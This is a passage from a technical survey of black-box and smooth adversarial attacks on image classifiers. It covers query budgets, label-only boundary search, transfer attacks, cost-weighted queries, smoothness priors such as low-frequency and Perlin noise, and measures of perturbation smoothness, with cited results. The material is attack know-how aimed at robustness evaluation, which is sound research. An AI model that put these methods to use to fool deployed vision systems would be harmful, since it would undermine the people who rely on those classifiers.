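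Restricting the search to changes of +ε or −ε, the largest allowed, loses little. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined 1,000 adversarial images that AutoAttack had made under an ℓ∞ budget and found that about 70% of the changes were exactly this size.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square Attack on ImageNet using the setup of Ilyas and colleagues, with ε = 0.05 in ℓ∞ and a limit of 10,000 queries. On Inception v3, the attack failed on 0.3% of images and took 197 queries on average. On ResNet-50, it never failed and averaged 73 queries. On VGG-16, the median was one query, so the starting stripes alone changed the label on at least half of the images. The ℓ2 version did worse on Inception v3 at ε = 5, failing on 7.1% of images and averaging 1,100 queries. All these counts are for a search that already uses a smoothness prior, because the attack changes images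 in solid squares.

A search without gradients can also find perturbations that a white-box attack misses. Andriushchenko and colleagues used ℓ2 perturbations to attack the MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. At ε = 2, the model kept 59.8% accuracy under PGD with 100 restarts, but only 16.7% under one run of Square Attack with 10,000 queries.

Under an ℓ∞ bound of ε = 0.3, where PGD works well on this model, Square Attack reduced the model's accuracy to 88.25%, almost the same as the best white-box result at the time, 88.13%. It needed up to 50 runs of 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per image.

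### Following the boundary with labels alone

When a model returns only a label, an attacker usually learns nothing from making a small change to a correctly classified image, because the label stays the same. Label-only attacks therefore start from an image the model already misclassifies, however different it looks, and move it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. They are minimum-norm attacks, and the perturbation shrinks as they use more queries.

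The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in 2017, uses only the model's outputs to search for adversarial perturbations by random walk. It takes a small random step, moves the image slightly towards the original, and keeps the result if the label is still wrong. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) report in *Rewriting the Budget* that the attack originally needed over 100,000 queries on ImageNet, and that later attacks reduced this by one to three orders of magnitude.

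HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, is one of these later attacks. It replaces the random step with an estimate of the gradient, and each round has three stages:

1. A binary search along the straight line between the misclassified image and the original finds a point on the decision boundary. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length.
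2. The attacker queries many random points close to the boundary point and adds up their directions, with a plus sign where the label is wrong and a minus sign where it is right.
3. The attack moves along the resulting direction, further into the misclassified region, and the next round starts from there.

A two-pixel example shows how an attacker can estimate a direction from labels. Suppose that, at the boundary, brightening pixel 1 lowers the margin four times as fast as darkening pixel 2, so the margin falls fastest in the direction (4, −1). The attacker tries brightening and darkening each pixel separately. The label is wrong after brightening pixel 1 or darkening pixel 2, and right after the other two changes. Adding the changes that made the label wrong and subtracting the others gives (2, −2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the true direction. These four labels don't show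 that pixel 1 matters more. If the attacker instead tries random directions that change both pixels, their signed average converges on the direction of (4, −1).

With Gaussian directions and a flat boundary in many dimensions, estimating the gradient from labels needs about π/2 (roughly 1.6) times as many queries as using scores for the same accuracy. Labels give information about the gradient only near the boundary, so each round has to begin with a binary search for the boundary. Salmani and colleagues note that label-only attacks still spend most of their queries on estimating the gradient.

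### How few queries could be enough

Each count so far shows that some attack succeeded with that many queries, but a better attack might need fewer. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) look for the minimum number of queries that any attacker would need. They consider an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows the data distribution, the correct labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training set. The attacker can request the model's labels for q inputs, and must then commit to a rule that assigns a perturbation to every input, without further queries. The query complexity is the smallest q that lets such an attacker cause at least half as many errors as a white-box attacker could, with 99% probability over the choice of training set. They assume two classes that never overlap and measure perturbations in ℓ2.

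Their lower bound comes from counting. Each label is one of two answers, so q queries can lead to at most 2^q different rules. Let P be the largest probability, over training sets, that any single rule succeeds. The attacker then succeeds with probability at most 2^q · P, and to fail with probability no greater than κ needs

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/P).

If no rule works on more than one in a million of the possible trained classifiers, and κ is 0.01, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. Because the bound is logarithmic in 1/P, it is small unless P is tiny. A bound of 1,000 queries requires a P of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

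Głuch and Urbanke prove large lower bounds on the number of queries for two artificial tasks. In the first, the classes are two parallel line segments in the plane, and the classifier gives each point the label of its nearest training example. The number of queries must grow in proportion to the number of training examples, because the boundary in each place depends only on nearby examples, so queries there give no information about the boundary elsewhere. The proof applies to an attacker who must reach a certain fixed share of the white-box errors, not necessarily half. If the boundary were a straight line, two binary searches would locate it, regardless of the number of training examples.

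In the other task, a network whose boundary is an ellipsoid separates two concentric spheres in d dimensions. The bound grows in proportion to d for perturbations of order 1/√d. The proof covers a simplified version of the network's errors, and Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that the real errors are at least as hard to exploit. They expect about d² queries to be enough, because specifying an ellipsoid takes about that many numbers.

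Another theorem gives a bound that rises slowly with accuracy. In an experiment that Głuch and Urbanke cite, a network trained on the spheres had an estimated error of 10⁻²⁰, although perturbations of length 0.18 could cause errors on half the inputs. At that error rate, the theorem would guarantee only about 64 queries, even if the mistakes of differently trained networks were spread perfectly evenly.

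None of this conflicts with Square Attack's 73 queries on ResNet-50, because Głuch and Urbanke's attacker must prepare a perturbation for every input at once using only labels, while Square Attack works on one image and sees scores. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) instead counts queries as a function of the number of points under attack. Its definition is stricter in another way, because the attacker must find an adversarial example for every point that has one.

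### Borrowing the gradient from a substitute

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a white-box attack on a similar model, called a substitute, and tries the resulting image on the target. This works when both models make the same mistakes. If no substitute exists, the attacker can collect inputs, query the target for their labels, and train one on the labeled inputs.

An attack that uses an existing substitute model needs only one query to the target, to check the result. Training a new substitute adds the queries that label its training data and the computation for training. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that comparisons of query efficiency leave out this computation, which is especially large for ImageNet.

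*GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network for 200 epochs. Training a substitute for that long on the dataset's 50,000 training images would take roughly 20 million passes, counting forward and backward passes separately. That is 20,000 passes per image if 1,000 images are attacked, but only 20 if a million are. These passes run on the attacker's own hardware, so they count towards the total computation but not towards a limit on queries to the target.

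Transfer attacks can also fail on most images. Wang and colleagues tested three of them at ε = 4/255 in ℓ∞. The attacks succeeded on 8–12% of images against an undefended CIFAR-10 network and on 8–20% against an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50. One of them, DeCoWA, succeeded on 8.0% of the ImageNet images when its perturbations were computed on the substitute model and on 94.9% when they were computed on the target itself, so most of the failures came from the mismatch between the two models.

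Wang and colleagues gave every attack the same substitute. They preferred adversarially trained substitutes for their own attack but acknowledged that these can be a poor match for an ordinary target. A closer match might give much higher rates.

### Query counts from 2025 and 2026

The GreedyPixel attack combines a substitute model with queries to the target. It uses the substitute's gradient to choose the order in which it visits the pixels. At each pixel, it tries all eight combinations of +ε and −ε in the three colour channels, and keeps the best one if it lowers the target's margin. A bad substitute therefore wastes queries but can't make the perturbation worse.

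The results below are for undefended networks, with ε = 4/255 in ℓ∞ and a limit of 20,000 queries. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 images from each dataset.

| Attack | Information used | CIFAR-10: average queries | CIFAR-10: success | ImageNet: average queries | ImageNet: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAA | Substitute only | 0 | 12.2% | 0 | 19.5% |
| SQBA | Substitute and queries | 17,418 | 13.0% | 15,538 | 21.6% |
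| GFCS | Substitute and queries | – | – | 12,217 | 42.2% |
| MCG | Pre-trained generator and queries | 745 | 99.5% | – | – |
| GreedyPixel | Substitute and queries | 1,997 | 100% | 13,152 | 60.0% |

MCG used the fewest queries of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10, but it relies on a generator network, and the query count doesn't include training that network. GreedyPixel does worse on ImageNet because it uses eight queries per pixel, so it can visit at most 2,500 pixels within the query limit.

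GreedyPixel's average of 13,152 queries on ResNet-50 isn't directly comparable with Square Attack's 73, because Square Attack had an ε of 0.05, about three times as large. Andriushchenko and colleagues also averaged over successful attacks only, while the averages in the table appear to include failed attacks, counted at or near the full query limit. Wang and colleagues didn't include Square Attack as a separate competitor, so their results don't show which of the two is more efficient under equal conditions.

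The same caution applies to the much lower counts in *GRAPE*. Suwandi and Yin fit a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the scores collected so far and use it to estimate the gradient and the uncertainty of that estimate. The attack first makes the queries that should reduce this uncertainty most, then moves in the direction with the largest expected improvement if the loss falls. On CIFAR-10, at ε = 0.2 in ℓ∞, it took an average of 341 queries to reach the first success, compared with 1,123 for the best competing method and 3,222 for plain random search. On MNIST, at ε = 0.3, it took 216, compared with 1,971 for random search. The averages come from 10 runs. Suwandi and Yin also compared success rates on 50 images per dataset with a limit of 2,000 queries, and GRAPE reached the highest rate earliest.

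An ε of 0.2 is more than six times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Suwandi and Yin also give the CIFAR-10 search space as 1,024 dimensions, one per pixel. A colour image has three values per pixel, so their attack seems to have searched a smaller space. They compared it mainly with other methods that fit a statistical model, and not with Square Attack or NES. Refitting the statistical model after each query also takes computation that the query count doesn't include.

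### When queries have different prices

All these comparisons treat every query as equally expensive. Salmani and colleagues consider label-only attacks on systems where some outputs have consequences, such as triggering a review by a person. They give a price of c to each query that the model still assigns to the original class, and a price of 1 to every other query:

total cost = c × (queries still in the original class) + (all other queries)

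Binary search is a poor choice when c is large, because about half of its queries fall in the class that costs c times as much. Salmani and colleagues start from the misclassified end of the line and test a point 1/(c + 1) of the way towards the other end of the interval. With c = 9, that is a tenth of the way, so if the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere, nine queries in ten fall in the lower-cost class. If each of those counts as 1, finding one position among 1,000 costs about 50 with binary search, which takes about 10 queries, and about 38 with the uneven search, which takes about 21. In their comparison at c = 1,000, binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as the uneven search.

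The gradient estimate changes in a similar way. The attack samples around a point slightly inside the misclassified region instead of one on the boundary, so fewer queries land in the expensive class. It then gives the rare expensive answers more weight. If 90% of the answers are cheap, each cheap one gets a weight of 0.1 and each expensive one 0.9. The calculation behind this assumes that the boundary is locally flat.

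Salmani and colleagues added both changes to existing attacks and tested them on 500 ImageNet images. At c = 1,000 and a total cost of 250,000, HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 perturbation fell from 23.7 to 12.3 on one network and from 22.5 to 10.7 on another. The gains were smaller when the costs were nearly equal. At c = 2 and a total cost of 10,000, HopSkipJump's median on the first network fell only from 2.24 to 2.13, and another attack, GeoDA, did slightly worse with the changes. For the CGBA attack at c = 1,000, the new gradient estimate alone gave smaller perturbations on both networks than the two changes combined.

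Earlier "stealthy" attacks minimised only the expensive queries and ignored the number of cheap ones. Salmani and colleagues report that a stealthy version of HopSkipJump can make around a million cheap queries for every 100 expensive ones. At c = 1,000, the expensive queries would cost 100,000 and the cheap ones a million, so the cheap queries would account for over 90% of the total.

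## Restricting the attack to smooth perturbations

In the earlier example with 2 × 2 blocks, a smoothness prior reduced the number of queries but could make the smallest perturbation larger. How good this tradeoff is on a real network depends on how much of its input gradient is smooth.

### Why the attacker needs a prior

Ilyas and colleagues treat gradient estimation as a regression problem. The attacker wants a unit vector whose inner product with the true gradient g is as large as possible on average. Each finite-difference measurement gives the slope of the loss along one direction, which is one linear equation in the d unknown values of g. After k measurements, the attacker has

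Ag = y

where each row of A is a direction and the matching entry of y is the slope along it. With 100 measurements and 268,203 unknowns, infinitely many gradients satisfy the equations exactly.

Least squares picks the shortest of these solutions. Suppose an image has three pixels and the gradient is (4, −1, 2). If the attacker measures the slopes for only the first two pixels, the shortest solution is (4, −1, 0). The measurements contain no information about the third value, and an attacker without a prior has no reason to prefer a positive guess to a negative one, so zero gives the smallest expected squared error.

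Ilyas and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimate has lower variance than least squares if the measurement errors are Gaussian. When there are far fewer measurements than unknowns, as here, they cite an earlier proof that the shortest solution has the smallest error among estimates that fit all the measurements.

They also argue that NES, the score-based attack they wanted to improve on, is almost the same as least squares. NES computes Aᵀy, while least squares computes Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y. The rows of A are random directions, which are nearly perpendicular in a space of this size, so AAᵀ is close to the identity matrix and the two estimates nearly agree. This makes the conclusion plausible, but the formal bound is much too loose to prove it for 300,000 input values and 100 queries. It allows the two estimates' inner products with the gradient to differ by 1.25‖g‖², while the least-squares inner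 product is only about 0.0003‖g‖².

One possible prior is sparsity, since a method called compressed sensing can recover a signal from few measurements if most of its values are near zero in some basis. Ilyas and colleagues looked for a basis in which the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images are sparse, trying pixels, wavelets and principal components, but didn't find one.

### Two priors on the gradient

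They did find two other regularities. One is that the gradient changes slowly during an attack. Along the path that NES takes, successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, averaged over 1,000 images. The correlation remained substantial even for steps with an ℓ2 length of 4, a typical size for a whole perturbation budget. (Durgule's much lower figure of 0.20 for one of his adversarially trained networks suggests that this prior may be weaker on some robust models.)

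Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar derivatives. Ilyas and colleagues divided the gradient into square tiles and replaced every value in a tile with the tile's average. The result's cosine similarity to the original gradient stayed fairly high even for large tiles. An attacker can therefore estimate one value per tile in each colour channel. With tiles six pixels wide, this reduces the number of unknowns on Inception v3 from 268,203 to about 7,500.

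Their attack uses both priors in a bandit algorithm, a method for repeated choices in which the player learns only the payoff of each choice made. It keeps a running guess v of the gradient and repeats these steps until the label flips:

1. Draw a random direction u and form two alternative guesses, v + δu and v − δu, where δ is a small number.
2. Move the image slightly along each guess and query the model. The guess that gives the higher loss is the better one.
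3. Shift v towards the better guess, by an amount proportional to the difference in loss.
4. Move the image one step along the new v and project it back onto the perturbation budget.

The attack applies the time prior by keeping v when the image changes, so each round improves the previous estimate. It applies the tile prior by storing one value per tile and copying it to all 36 pixels in the tile before each query.

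Ilyas and colleagues tested the attack on Inception v3 with ε = 0.05 in ℓ∞ and a limit of 10,000 queries. The last column of the table counts each failure as 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Average queries, successes only | Failures | Average queries, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 3,600 |
| Bandit with time prior | 1,781 | 11.6% | 2,700 |
| Bandit with both priors | 1,117 | 4.6% | 1,500 |

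The time prior does not lower the average number of queries in the first column because the attack now succeeds on harder images, which raise the average. On the images that NES could also solve, the average falls from 1,735 queries to 1,214 with the time prior and to 703 with both priors. In ℓ2, both priors together reduce the failure rate from 34.4% to 15.5%.

The gains are less consistent on other networks. Ilyas and colleagues tuned the attack's settings on Inception v3 and reused them on VGG-16, where the bandit attack failed on 17.2% of images in ℓ2, compared with 11.6% for NES.

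### Searching only the low frequencies

Frequency, or how quickly a pattern alternates across the image, describes smoothness more naturally than tiles, which have sharp edges. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) uses the discrete cosine transform, which is also part of JPEG compression. The transform writes each colour channel as a sum of cosine waves, from a constant up to waves that alternate at every pixel, and preserves a perturbation's ℓ2 length.

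The attacker keeps only the lowest fraction r of the frequencies in each direction and sets the other coefficients to zero. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. With r = 1/8, 28 × 28 coefficients remain in each of the three channels, or 2,352 in total, 1/64 of the original number.

Guo and colleagues tested how dense the errors are in this subspace by adding random noise of a fixed length to 1,000 ImageNet images and recording how often ResNet-50's prediction changed. Noise from the full space changed the prediction least often, and noise with r near 1/8 changed it most often.

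They also ran Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack inside the subspace, to see how much larger the perturbations have to be. At each step, the attack applies the cosine transform to the gradient and discards the high frequencies. The size in the table is the mean squared change per value.

| Frequencies kept in each direction | Dimensions | Mean squared error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |
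| 1/8 | 2,352 | 6.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |
| 1/16 | 588 | 1.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 95.5% |
| 1/32 | 147 | 1.56 × 10⁻⁴ | 56.0% |

With 2,352 dimensions, the attack still succeeds on every image, but the mean squared error rises by a factor of 2.5, and the typical ℓ2 norm of the perturbation grows from about 2.0 to 3.2. With 147 dimensions, nearly half of the attacks fail. The average perturbation in that row is slightly smaller than in the row above, presumably because only the easier images are left in the average.

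The restriction also reduced the number of queries in two black-box attacks on ResNet-50. The label-only Boundary Attack needed a median of 4,020 queries to get the mean squared error below 0.001, and the low-frequency version needed 1,128. For NES, with a randomly chosen target class, the median fell from 22,389 to 12,444. When Guo and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack until the average perturbation was smaller, with an ℓ2 length of about 7, the restriction reduced the average number of queries from 14,217 to 2,926. They describe the overall reduction as two- to fourfold.

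### The trade-off in a linear model

Guo and colleagues don't give a formula for what an attacker gains or loses by searching a subspace, but the linear model from the start supplies one. Let the subspace have d′ dimensions, and let w′ be the part of the weight vector w that lies in it. Write α² for the share of the squared gradient norm that the subspace holds:

α² = ‖w′‖₂² / ‖w‖₂²

A perturbation inside the subspace changes the score only through w′, so the smallest one that flips the label has length m/‖w′‖₂. This is 1/α times the unrestricted minimum, m/‖w‖₂.

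For the number of queries, the √(d/k) rule applies as it did to NES. With q random directions in the full space, the perturbation needs a length of

m / (‖w‖₂ √(q/d)).

With q′ random directions inside the subspace, where the minimum is 1/α times as large, it needs a length of

m / (α‖w‖₂ √(q′/d′)).

Setting the two lengths equal gives

q/q′ = α²d/d′.

So for perturbations of the same size, the restriction divides the number of queries by α²d/d′.

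A random subspace holds a share of the gradient equal to its share of the dimensions, so α² = d′/d. Restricting the attack to such a subspace therefore saves no queries, and the smallest perturbation grows by a factor of √(d/d′), as Fawzi and colleagues found. A prior saves queries only if its subspace holds a larger share of the gradient than of the dimensions. Ilyas and colleagues measured α directly for tiles, since the cosine similarity between a gradient and its tiled version equals α.

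The white-box errors in the table above give an estimate of α² for low frequencies. Mean squared error is proportional to the squared length, so for r = 1/8

α² ≈ 2.78/6.94 ≈ 0.40.

So 1.6% of the dimensions account for about 40% of the squared gradient. The smallest perturbation grows by a factor of 1.6, and the predicted number of queries falls by a factor of 0.40 × 64, or about 26. With r = 1/16, α² is about 0.17, the perturbation grows by a factor of 2.4, and the predicted number of queries falls by a factor of 44. These are estimates from the linear model, not results that Guo and colleagues report, and they are rough because the attack takes many steps and the gradient changes along the way.

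### Why the measured saving is smaller

The predicted 26-fold saving is far larger than the two- to fourfold saving that Guo and colleagues observed. For NES, most of the difference comes from the choice of subspace. They ran NES with r = 1/2, which reduces the number of dimensions by a factor of only 4. That subspace contains the one for r = 1/8, so its α² is between about 0.4 and 1. The predicted saving is therefore between 1.6 and 4, and they observed 1.8.

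The Boundary Attack used smaller subspaces, with r between 1/4 and 1/32, so the linear model predicts a much larger reduction in queries than the observed factor of 3.6. Part of even that reduction comes from making fewer queries per iteration rather than from restricting the frequency. The original attack makes two queries in each iteration, one after its random step and one after moving towards the original image, while the low-frequency version makes only one. The median number of iterations falls from about 2,010 to 1,128, again a factor of 1.8.

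The rest of the gap probably comes from work that doesn't shrink with the number of dimensions. The attack counts as successful once the perturbation's ℓ2 length is below 12.27, about six times the white-box average. The linear model needs roughly 150,528/36, or 4,200, queries to reach that size in the full space and 160 in the subspace. But the Boundary Attack starts from random noise and moves toward the original image in small steps, rather than estimating a gradient and then jumping to the boundary. Each step initially covers 1% of the remaining distance, so halving the distance at that rate takes about 70 successful steps, however good the directions are. The attack also tried several values of r on each image and gradually dropped the worst, which used additional queries.

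One of their results contradicts the linear model, which predicts that a small subspace gives quick early progress but a larger final perturbation. In the Boundary Attack, larger values of r made the perturbation shrink quickly for about 2,500 iterations and then stall, while smaller values were slower at first but eventually produced small perturbations. The best r also varied between images. An evaluator should therefore use α²d/d′ to identify promising subspaces, but still measure the number of queries.

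### Perlin noise and random fields

A frequency cutoff makes every wave below it equally likely and excludes every wave above it. Two other priors replace this sharp cutoff with a distribution over smooth patterns.

Perlin noise is a method from computer graphics for drawing natural-looking textures, such as clouds, whose brightness varies gradually. In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) drew the random steps of the Boundary Attack from Perlin noise instead of independent Gaussian values. They tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images and Inception v3, with a random target class for each image. An attack succeeded if it reached the target class with an ℓ2 perturbation below 25.89.

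Perlin noise raised the attack's success rate within 15,000 queries from 33% to 57%. With the noise, the attack reached 31% after 5,000 queries, almost matching the original attack with about a third of the queries. This is consistent with the two- to fourfold reduction in queries from using the cosine transform, although the tasks differ.

Brunner and colleagues also tried a prior on where to change the image. The attack's starting picture may already resemble the original in some regions, so a mask makes the random steps smaller there and larger where the pictures differ. The mask alone raised the success rate to 44%. Combining it with Perlin noise raised the rate to 80%, and adding the gradient of a substitute model raised it to 85%. The priors seem to supply different information, since they help more together than separately.

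Perlin noise has a fixed shape that doesn't depend on the model under attack. *Gaussian MRF Covariance Modeling for Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Sahu, Shukla and Kolter, 2020) instead fits a prior to the target model's gradients, using a Gaussian Markov random field, a probability distribution in which each gradient value depends directly only on its neighbours. The field typically has three or four parameters, such as one for the overall scale and one for the link between adjacent pixels. For ImageNet models, Sahu et al. estimated these parameters from ten extra images with ten queries each, which added an average of 0.2 queries per attacked image.

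With such a prior, a measurement at one pixel also gives information about pixels that the attacker hasn't measured. Suppose two neighbouring derivatives have the same variance and a correlation of 0.9. If the attacker measures a slope of 4 at one pixel, the best estimate for its neighbour is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, whereas least squares would guess zero. For the whole image, the estimate is

ĝ = (Λ + AᵀA/σ²)⁻¹ Aᵀy/σ²

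where Λ is the inverse of the prior's covariance matrix and σ² is the variance of the measurement errors. If Λ is a multiple of the identity, so that the prior contains no links between pixels, this approaches the least-squares solution as the errors become small. The regression by Ilyas and colleagues is therefore a special case of it.

For a 224 × 224 colour image, Λ has 150,528 rows and columns, too many to handle directly. Because the field has the same form everywhere in the image, a Fourier transform turns Λ into a list of numbers, one per wave. It also identifies the best directions to query, which are the lowest-frequency waves, where the gradient is likely to be largest under the prior. The attack measures the slope along these waves, estimates the gradient once and takes a single FGSM step.

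Sahu and colleagues compared their attack with others on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 0.05 in ℓ∞ and a limit of 1,000 queries. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, with each failure counted as 1,000 queries in the last column.

| Attack | Success | Average queries, successes only | Average queries, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 55.7% | 464 | 702 |
| NES with Fourier waves | 70.5% | 406 | 581 |
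| Bandit with both priors | 77.5% | 190 | 373 |
| Random field | 92.0% | 84 | 157 |
| Parsimonious | 97.3% | 179 | 201 |

Parsimonious, which treats the attack as a combinatorial search, succeeds more often than the random field but uses more queries. Sahu and colleagues found that the random field was ahead with fewer than about 450 queries and slightly behind with more. This is expected of a one-step attack, since extra queries improve its estimate of the gradient but can't correct for changes in the gradient along the step.

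The two NES rows show that choosing smooth directions helps even without the rest of the method. In a separate test on MNIST, Sahu and colleagues removed the links between pixels from their prior. The attack then did worse than white-box FGSM at every query count they tried, up to 200, whereas with the links it overtook FGSM after about 75 queries.

A black-box estimate can beat the true gradient. Their explanation is that the prior brings in information from other images. Another possible reason is that FGSM uses the slope at a single point, while their measurements compare losses at points a noticeable distance apart, which may better reflect the effect of a full-sized step.

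None of these studies directly compares Perlin noise with the random field. An attacker using the random field needs scores to fit its parameters and estimate the gradient. An attacker using Perlin noise needs only labels, but has to choose the noise's frequency in advance.

### Smooth perturbations when the gradient is available

A white-box attacker can already compute the gradient, so a smoothness prior can't reduce the number of queries in the same way. The attacker may still want smooth perturbations because printers and cameras lose fine detail, filters remove high frequencies, and a viewer may mistake a gradual change in brightness for a shadow.

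*SmoothFool*, by Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, builds smoothness into DeepFool. For a linear model, it blurs the weight vector to get a smooth direction ŵ, then moves along it until the score reaches zero:

δ = −m ŵ / (w·ŵ)

The length of this perturbation is the unrestricted minimum divided by the cosine of the angle between w and ŵ. In the two-pixel example, the margin falls fastest in the direction (4, −1). A mild blur that gives each pixel three quarters of its own value and a quarter of its neighbour's changes this to (2.75, 0.25). The cosine is 0.94, so the perturbation is 6% longer than the minimum. Averaging the two pixels completely gives (1.5, 1.5) and a cosine of 0.51, so the perturbation is almost twice as long as the minimum.

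On a deep network, the attack first runs DeepFool to find a nearby point on the boundary and computes w there. It then blurs w to get ŵ, moves the image along ŵ, and repeats these steps if the label hasn't changed. Dabouei and colleagues note that the gradients of deep networks contain a lot of high-frequency detail, so ŵ can differ greatly from w and the required move can push pixels outside the valid range. To correct this, the attack blurs the map of out-of-range pixels and subtracts a correction from the whole neighbourhood, repeating until every pixel is valid. Ordinary clipping would leave sharp edges because it cuts off each pixel separately.

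A fixed blur ignores the content of the picture. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, argue that a perturbation should be smooth only where the image is. A gradual change is hard to see in a clear sky, but fur or a sharp outline can hide rougher changes. Their method links neighbouring pixels with a weight that is large when their colours are similar. Given a rough perturbation z, it finds a smoothed version r that minimises

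(a/2) Σ wᵢⱼ ‖r̂ᵢ − r̂ⱼ‖² + (1 − a) ‖r − z‖²

where wᵢⱼ is the weight between pixels i and j, r̂ is r rescaled by each pixel's total weight, and a sets the amount of smoothing. The first term penalises differences between similar neighbours and the second keeps r close to z. Across an edge in the picture, wᵢⱼ is small, so the perturbation can change abruptly there.

Zhang and colleagues added this smoothing to two white-box attacks, an ℓ2 version of PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack. These are the average ℓ2 sizes of the successful perturbations on 1,000 ImageNet images, with success rates in brackets:

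| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 v2 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.80 (100%) | 3.63 (100%) |
| PGD with smoothing | 2.10 (96%) | 4.80 (93%) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.91 (99%) | 9.84 (99%) |
| Carlini–Wagner with smoothing | 3.00 (99%) | 5.99 (98%) |

Smoothing makes PGD's perturbations larger, as one would expect from an added restriction, but it makes Carlini and Wagner's smaller, which surprised Zhang and colleagues. A restriction can't reduce the true minimum, so the original Carlini and Wagner attack must have stopped well above that minimum, and smoothing helped the optimiser. Plain PGD found smaller perturbations than either version of the Carlini and Wagner attack, which confirms that the original stopped too early. An evaluator who compared only the last two rows could wrongly conclude that requiring smoothness lowers the minimum perturbation size.

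The attack by Zhang and colleagues is weaker on some images, such as those made of flat stripes, which leave few ways for a perturbation to be smooth in the same places as the image. One such image needed one of the largest perturbations in the ImageNet tests. They support their claim about visibility with magnified examples rather than a test with viewers.

SmoothFool suits evaluators concerned about printing or filtering, which affect the whole image in the same way. Smoothing guided by the image is more suitable when the concern is whether people will notice the perturbation, but it can leave sharp edges that a printer or filter would weaken.

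### Measuring how smooth a perturbation is

To compare smooth attacks, evaluators need a number for smoothness. Dabouei and colleagues blur the perturbation r with a filter h and measure what the blur removes:

roughness = ‖r − h∗r‖₂²

where h∗r is the blurred version. They also divide this by ‖r‖₂² to get a relative measure. Take a one-dimensional filter that gives each value half of its own weight and a quarter of each neighbour's. A constant perturbation passes through unchanged and has a relative roughness of 0. One that alternates between +1 and −1 disappears completely and has a relative roughness of 1. The division matters because halving a perturbation cuts its absolute roughness to a quarter without changing its shape.

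Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (February 2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, propose three measures of smoothness. Two compare a perturbation with filtered versions of itself, one using Gaussian blurs and the other frequency cutoffs. Both average over many filter strengths and give less weight to the strongest filters. The third predicts each pixel from the values and slopes at its neighbours and records the size of the prediction errors. All three are negated, so higher values mean smoother perturbations.

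Duhme and colleagues used these measures to study how the choice of norm affects attacks that have no smoothness prior. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms are the p = 1 and p = 2 cases of ‖δ‖ₚ, the p-th root of the sum of |δᵢ|ᵖ, and p can also take any value in between. Low values of p favour perturbations concentrated in a few pixels, which tend to stand out from their neighbours. They varied p in steps of 0.05 on nine networks and four datasets. For each p, they chose the budget that reduced accuracy to a third of its normal value, so that all the attacks were equally effective.

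Perturbations became smoother as p rose, but the improvement levelled off at about p = 1.4. Sparsity, the degree to which a few pixels account for most of the change, peaked near 1.3 and fell steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. The best compromise between smoothness and sparsity was usually at a p of 1.3 to 1.5. The best values for convolutional networks clustered near 1.3, while those for transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, varied more and were often 1.4 to 1.5.

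The sparsity results near p = 1 are hard to interpret because Duhme and colleagues used a different attack algorithm at exactly 1. None of the three smoothness measures, as defined, divides by the size of the perturbation, so a smaller perturbation with the same shape counts as smoother. Choosing the budget by its effect on accuracy doesn't make the perturbations equal in size. Part of the apparent gain in smoothness could therefore come from smaller perturbations. A relative measure like the one in SmoothFool would separate smoothness from size.

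### Do smooth attacks help against adversarially trained models?

Most of the savings so far were measured on undefended networks. Adversarial training changes the gradient, so it could raise or lower α², the share of the gradient that lies in a smooth subspace.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker tested low-frequency attacks on defended models in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019). According to Guo and colleagues' summary, the attacks transferred much better to defended models and got past all the top-placed defences from a 2017 competition. Perturbations made only of high frequencies didn't have the same advantage, so the benefit can't come just from searching fewer dimensions. This agrees with the linear formula, in which a subspace of the same size saves fewer queries if its α² is smaller. But according to Brunner and colleagues, many of the winning defences relied on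 removing noise, so the attacks' success against the whole group is little evidence of how well they work against adversarial training in particular.

The following year's competition gives clearer evidence. Brunner and colleagues learned from other participants that most of its winning models used ensemble adversarial training, in which a model trains on perturbations computed for several other models. None of the best models, they learned, relied on removing noise. Attacks had 1,000 queries for each of 200 small images. A simple attack that added random Gaussian noise and kept the smallest perturbation that worked produced perturbations with a median ℓ2 size of 11.15 against the top five models. Replacing the Gaussian noise with Perlin noise reduced this to 4.28. In the linear model, a random perturbation 2.6 times shorter corresponds to about 2.6², or 7, times fewer queries.

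The effect was smaller with a better search. In the targeted version of the Boundary Attack, Perlin noise reduced the median from 20.2 to 15.1, and adding a substitute model's gradient reduced it further to 9.5. So smoothness helped against adversarially trained models when queries were scarce, although these were models from 2018.

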